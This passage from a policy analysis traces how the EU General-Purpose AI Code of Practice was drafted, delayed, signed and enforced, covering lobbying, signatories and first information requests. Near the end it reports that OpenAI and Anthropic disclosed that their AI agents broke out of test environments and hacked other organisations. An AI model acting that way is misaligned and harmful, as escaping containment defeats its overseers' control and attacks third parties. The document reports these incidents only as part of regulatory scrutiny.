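The best available test is the treatment of large-scale illegal discrimination, a change for which the investigators obtained the companies' lobby papers. The second draft divided risks into "systemic risks", which providers had to assess, and "additional risks for consideration", which were optional. Discrimination was on the mandatory list. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that it belonged among the optional risks. In the third draft, the chairs moved it there. (Torchio and Goodger seem to date the move to the second draft, but then the companies would have had nothing to ask for.)

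After the move, only four risks remained mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Providers had to consider discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups pointed out that external assessors would look only at the risks a provider had identified. If a provider left out discrimination, the assessors would have no reason to examine it.

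So two companies asked for a specific change and got it, but their pressure is not the only plausible explanation. The chairs appear to have read the Act as covering only risks that arise from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler systems can also discriminate, so on that reading discrimination fits poorly on the mandatory list. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this interpretation and notes that the Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. The chairs may have been wrong about the law, but they could have reached their view without pressure from Google or Microsoft.

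The evidence also does not connect the change to the provider workshops. The lobby papers went to member states, which any organisation with enough staff could lobby. A place on the workshop list did not guarantee success either. The AI company Hugging Face was on the list, but in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft, it still objected to the choice of systemic risks, as it had since the first draft.

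Lobbying probably made the change more likely, since the request was so specific and the result matched it. But the companies' main influence may have come from their freedom to refuse to sign. Meta said in February 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and a civil society representative told the investigators that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke". Providers would have had that leverage even if the AI Office had never held a separate workshop. The minutes of the January 2025 workshops, the last before the third draft, could show whether Google or Microsoft also raised discrimination directly with the chairs.

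## What the process delivered against what was announced

In September 2024 the European Commission announced that the four working groups would meet three times, and that it would publish the final Code and present it at a closing plenary in April 2025. The groups did meet three times. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, 283 days after the kick-off plenary and 69 days after the legal deadline.

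### The reasons for the delay

The timetable had almost no slack. By November 2024, when the first draft appeared, the European Commission had already moved the closing plenary to May 2025, although the law required the Code to be finished by 2 May.

In early May 2025 the AI Office told participants to expect the Code "ahead of August 2025". In an explanation quoted by LexisNexis (2025), the AI Office said it had prioritised longer feedback cycles, "as requested by all stakeholders", and wanted to allow four weeks for a consultation on its guidelines, a separate document that clarifies which models the rules cover.

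Longer comment periods explain only part of the delay. Over the three rounds, participants had 18 more days for written comments than originally planned. Comments on the third draft closed on 30 March, and the plenary received no new draft in the next 102 days.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice*, reports a further reason: the Commission was trying to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. STM, a publishers' association, similarly reports in *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that the US Mission to the EU had asked the AI Office for a more flexible text that better protected trade secrets. Rightsholders were also unhappy with the third draft, and several governments, including Spain's, wanted a comprehensive revision.

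The AI Office could probably have published a Code by 2 May, but leading providers might have refused to sign it. Looking for a version they would accept probably took up more of those 102 days than dealing with comments from the plenary did.

### A closing plenary without the text

The closing plenary took place on 3 July 2025, before the AI Office had published either the Code or the guidelines. *AI Act: Review of the final plenary session* (Szczepanski, 2025) reports that nearly a thousand stakeholders attended and that the Office presented both documents.

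The meeting therefore delivered only half of what was promised. Participants heard about a document that they could not read for another week, so they could not check what the chairs had done with their comments. Providers were supposed to say at the meeting whether they expected to use the Code, but they could not easily do so unless they had already seen the text, as Nemitz and Oueslati allege some had.

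The Star's *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025) reports that, on the day of the plenary, the AI Board was still discussing when the Code would start to apply and was considering the end of 2025.

### From four working groups to three chapters

The final Code contains 40 measures, by Marcelin and Apraxine's count, in three chapters. The table shows which group's subject went into which chapter.

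| Working group | Chapter | Who it is for | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, transparency side | Transparency | All providers | A standard form for documenting the model, which marks what may go to the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers |
| 1, copyright side | Copyright | All providers | Limits on collecting protected works, safeguards against infringing output, and a contact point and complaints procedure for rightsholders |
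| 2, 3 and 4 | Safety and Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | A framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, external evaluation, cybersecurity and incident reporting |

The three chapters first appeared in the third draft, as Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) notes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, publishes a web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which lists groups 2, 3 and 4 together as the chapter's source.

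Merging the three groups' work made the Code easier to use, because a company whose models carry no systemic risk can ignore the Safety and Security chapter. The merger also reduced the problem of subjects, such as third-party audits, that could belong to more than one group.

The Code answered only some of the questions that the Act had left open. The AI Office was to specify in a template how detailed a summary of training data must be, but it had not published the template when the Code came out. On systemic risk, the Code gives providers a procedure but lets them write their own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider sets these criteria in advance, assesses the model against them, and takes further measures until the model meets them.

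Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that such wide discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight. They also find that the Code requires extensive measures on cybersecurity and against misuse. The leaders of Working Group 3 apparently included no cybersecurity specialist, but this does not seem to have weakened the Code's coverage of that subject.

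### Commitment 8, traced back to its working group

Commitment 8 of the Safety and Security chapter covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. This was the territory of Working Group 4, on internal risk management and governance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes its three measures:

- Under Measure 8.1, the provider defines and allocates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It describes this allocation in its Safety and Security Framework, the document on how it manages systemic risk.
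- Under Measure 8.2, it gives the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Under Measure 8.3, it promotes a healthy risk culture, so that these people take a balanced approach to risk.

The commitment matches Working Group 4's subject, but the three groups share the credit for the chapter, so the match does not establish who drafted the commitment or whose comments shaped it.

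The Commission published the study on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the Code, to explain how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. It analyses the wording and purpose of each measure and related law, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the results into priorities and a detailed checklist.

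The Code was meant to spell out vague legal duties, but it was itself too general for a compliance officer to learn from it alone exactly whom to appoint. This is not necessarily a drafting failure, because a start-up and a company with thousands of employees cannot divide responsibilities in the same way.

### Adequacy and the first signatures

On 1 August 2025, the AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment that the Code was adequate. The assessment had taken 22 days, and the providers' duties began on 2 August. If the Code had arrived by 2 May, the two bodies would have had three months to assess it before those duties began.

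The Commission announced the first 26 signatories the same day, Kroet reported. They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. TechInformed reports that the list included no Chinese companies and that xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the rest of the Code "overreach". Two weeks earlier, it had been unclear whether the Commission would accept a partial signature. xAI must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

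Meta refused to sign any chapter. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said on 18 July that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Other large technology companies also objected that the Code went beyond the Act, and external evaluation was one of the more controversial requirements. The final text cannot fully explain Meta's decision, because the company had already announced in February that it would not sign.

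### The list in 2026

As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, and xAI as a signatory to one chapter. In April, the Commission had listed 28. Eight of those names were no longer listed, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, and one, AI Studio Delta, had been added.

The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals. None of the eight was a leading model developer, so the AI Office may have removed them before enforcement began because they did not count as providers, or they may have withdrawn. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on both lists. Apple and Hugging Face, which were reportedly invited to the provider workshops, were on neither.

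The AI Office persuaded most of the best-known Western developers to sign the code, which was far from certain in the spring of 2025. Meta and the Chinese developers are the most significant non-signatories.

### What MEPs and rightsholders thought of the result

Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two MEPs who led the European Parliament's work on implementing the Act, welcomed the Code as a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They believed it did so despite intense lobbying, time pressure and geopolitical tension. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that they also said the Code's effectiveness would depend on how well the AI Office monitored companies.

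Benifei's support carries some weight because he had joined the MEPs' letter of protest in July 2024. But both MEPs also wanted companies to sign, which gave them a reason to present the Code favourably.

A broad coalition of rightsholders warned that the third draft could undermine protections in existing law. Marcelin and Apraxine report that rightsholders saw improvements in the final version but remained dissatisfied.

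One dispute concerned robots.txt, a file that specifies which of a website's pages automated programs may collect. Signatories commit to following it and "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". Rightsholders object that robots.txt was not designed for reserving copyright and gives them too few options. But at least six other standards exist and rightsholders have not agreed on a replacement, so the chairs could hardly have named one that satisfied them all. The word "appropriate" still leaves room for dispute over which other protocols a provider must follow.

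### What the Code does for signatories

According to the Commission, signatories have less administrative work and more legal certainty than providers that prove compliance in other ways. They also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. When the first companies signed, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

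The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Under the Code's terms, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, even full adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", and the AI Office can still examine whether a signatory has met the law.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement does not start until August 2027 (European Commission, 2025, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

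The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Commissioner Virkkunen said they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), puts the number of recipients at more than 30, which would exceed the number of signatories.

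*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* is by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. On his reading, the AI Office expected each company to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the Code has become the benchmark even for companies that refused to sign it, such as Meta.

### Has the Commission opened a formal investigation?

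As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic, the two companies under the closest scrutiny. Both had disclosed that their AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings to open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

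OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, so signing does not protect a company from questions. The Act exempts research, and the incidents occurred during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers them. The Code's Safety and Security chapter, however, requires monitoring both before and after a model's release, so the AI Office may find that a signatory broke a voluntary commitment without being able to prove that it broke the law.

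In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three groups that followed the drafting (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) ask the EU to enforce both the Act and the Code fully. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify information such as computing use and test results.

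### The same method for AI-generated content

The AI Office used a similar process for a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which it planned to finish in early June 2026. According to CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage*, it again held three rounds of meetings and workshops, but with two working groups instead of four. One covered how providers of generative AI systems technically mark and detect content, and the other covered disclosure by deployers, the organisations that use such systems to produce text or deepfakes.

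This time the groups matched from the beginning the parties that would have to comply. The general-purpose code adopted that arrangement only in its third draft. The AI Office was also more open about the first meetings, publishing minutes and a participant list.

The familiar disagreements continued under the new arrangement. Industry worried about cost and technical feasibility, while civil society and researchers wanted stronger safeguards. Smaller companies warned that large platforms could afford complex watermarking more easily than small ones.

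More than 180 organisations were on the first list of signatories, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), compared with 26 for the general-purpose code. The difference is weak evidence of which process worked better, because far more organisations generate or publish AI content than develop general-purpose models.
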